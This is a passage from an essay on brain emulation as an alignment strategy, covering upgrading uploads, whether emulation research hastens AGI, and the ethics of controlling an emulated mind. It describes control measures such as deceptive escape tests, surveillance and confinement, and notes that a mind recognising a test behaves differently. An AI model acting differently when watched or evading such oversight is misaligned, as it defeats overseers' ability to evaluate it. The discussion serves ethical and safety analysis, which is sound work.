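Some people who favour uploading don't expect its usefulness to come from speed. If the problem is too hard for living researchers, the same minds at 5× may just fail sooner. The commenter on the dialogue who put more hope in upgrading uploads did not expect upgrading to be easy. Another reader replied that it may not be necessary to choose between speed and upgrading, since fast researchers could work out how to do the upgrading.

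One crude way to make uploads smarter would be to copy one, make small random changes to each copy's brain, keep the copies that score best on intelligence tests, and repeat. Nobody would have to understand why a change worked. But most random changes to a brain do harm, so the method would create many damaged people. It could also shift an upload's values unnoticed, because the tests measure only intelligence. Long gaps between rounds would give the improved minds time to look for such shifts and redesign the method, or to end the process once they were a little smarter than people and return to alignment research.

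This would be slow at modest speed. If each changed copy has to live a subjective year before anyone can judge her character, a round takes a year at 1× and 2.4 months at 5×. Developers running fifty copies at a time at 5× could test 250 variants a year. That is very few for a search through random changes to a brain, so the developers would need some theory of which changes were worth trying.

The memo's author doubts that a person is a good starting point. Small chemical changes alter people's personalities, and making someone much more intelligent is a far larger change. Changing a person would probably also be harder to interpret than changing an artificial system whose design the developers control. The strategy would require everyone to leave AI systems alone in the meantime, even though they would be better and easier to improve.

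### Whether emulation research would speed up AI

Working on emulation could bring dangerous AI closer. Long before researchers can run a whole brain, they will have partial models, such as an accurate simulation of how one kind of neuron learns. AI developers don't need a complete emulation and could use whatever makes their systems more capable. The harm would therefore come before any benefit, which depends on the project succeeding.

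A project can't easily avoid this by leaving out the dangerous parts. AI developers would probably most like to know how the brain learns, and an emulation built without that knowledge couldn't learn, so it would be of little use as a researcher. Wiring maps may be safer to produce, because they don't reveal how the connections change. Secrecy might help, but a project with thousands of staff would have to keep its methods from leaking for years.

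The memo's author reaches a much less worrying estimate by multiplying two numbers. The first is the share of AI progress that comes from neuroscience, which they put at 3%, with a range of 1 to 10%. Most major advances in deep learning owed little or nothing to brain research, and the AI industry spends many times more than the relevant parts of neuroscience do. The second is the share of that neuroscience that a $100 million investment would represent, about 7%. The product is 0.21% of a year, so the investment would bring AGI forward by less than a day, with a range of 0.2 to about four days.

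This calculation relies on history, but the worry is about something that hasn't happened yet. Neuroscience may have contributed little because it has never come close to explaining how a brain learns, which is what an emulation project sets out to do. The author roughly estimates a 20% chance per decade of a discovery that saves AI developers five years, and calls this generous. That corresponds to the upper figure of 10%, at which small grants still look harmless but a crash programme might not. If the programme doubled the world's spending on relevant neuroscience, it would bring AGI forward by about five weeks for every year it ran.

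The host of the dialogue suggested that, if timelines are short, it may no longer matter whether emulation research hastens AGI. If AGI arrives before anyone has worked out how neurons learn, the research can't have hastened it much. The danger would be greater under a long moratorium, when AI developers could not simply train larger models and might use a half-finished brain model to make progress. But emulations at modest speed would also be most useful during a long moratorium.

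### Uses without a deadline

An emulation that did no research could still be useful, because alignment researchers might study it as a working example of human values. The memo's author thinks they could learn most of the same things more easily by studying language models, which have absorbed a great deal of human moral reasoning, and by questioning living people. One person's values also might not be representative, and each additional person would have to die to be scanned. But experimenters could put the same emulated mind in the same situation twice, changing one thing, which they can't do with a living person.

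Schons is more interested in medicine and brain science. He hopes researchers could try some experiments on a model before trying them on patients, for example to find which neurons a treatment for mental illness should target. A generic brain might be enough, and it could run at 1× or slower, since the patients would otherwise wait for ordinary research. He also suggests that emulations could show which patterns of neural firing make a life miserable or blissful, though some of those experiments would make the emulation itself miserable if it is conscious.

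### The people doing the work

Bradley and Saad argue that aligning a being that has moral interests is likely to wrong her in at least ten ways. In their scenario, OpenMind combines scans from thousands of volunteers into an emulation called Emma. OpenMind deceives her about whether she has escaped, to see what she would do. It punishes unwanted thoughts with fear until she stops having them, watches her constantly, deletes thousands of her copies and finally rents her out without pay. Bradley and Saad present Emma's story as an illustration rather than a forecast, and they allow that there may be an ethical way to align emulations.

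Several of these wrongs are also precautions that a careful project would take. Supervising an emulation means watching her, and keeping the building secure means confining her even if she wants to leave. Testing her means deceiving her, because a test she recognises shows little about how she would behave outside. The less the operators trust an emulation, the more of these precautions they have to take, so Shulman's untrustworthy assistants would probably be treated worst.

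A trusted researcher could agree to much of it in advance, which Emma never did. But she would be agreeing on behalf of someone who might live another ten subjective years and change her mind. The operators would then have to either let that person stop, and perhaps lose their mathematician halfway through a proof, or force her to work.

High running costs add to the pressure. At the memo's price of $8,000 per subjective hour, eight hours of sleep cost $64,000. OpenMind saves that money by resetting Emma to a rested state whenever she tires, which erases her memory of everything since that state was saved.

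Slow and expensive emulations would at least limit how many could be run. One stage of Emma's training runs through about ten million subjective years in just under two calendar years. At 5× speed, matching that would take a million copies running throughout and about 20 billion H100s, 200 times the world's projected stock at the end of 2027. A project with 50 emulations could do far less harm in total, but it could treat each one just as badly.

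OpenMind might try to make up for the harm by giving Emma plenty of pleasure. Bradley and Saad answer with an example from the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, who could not justify punching a colleague by having once supported her pay rise. A good life for one copy also cannot make up for what the operators did to another.
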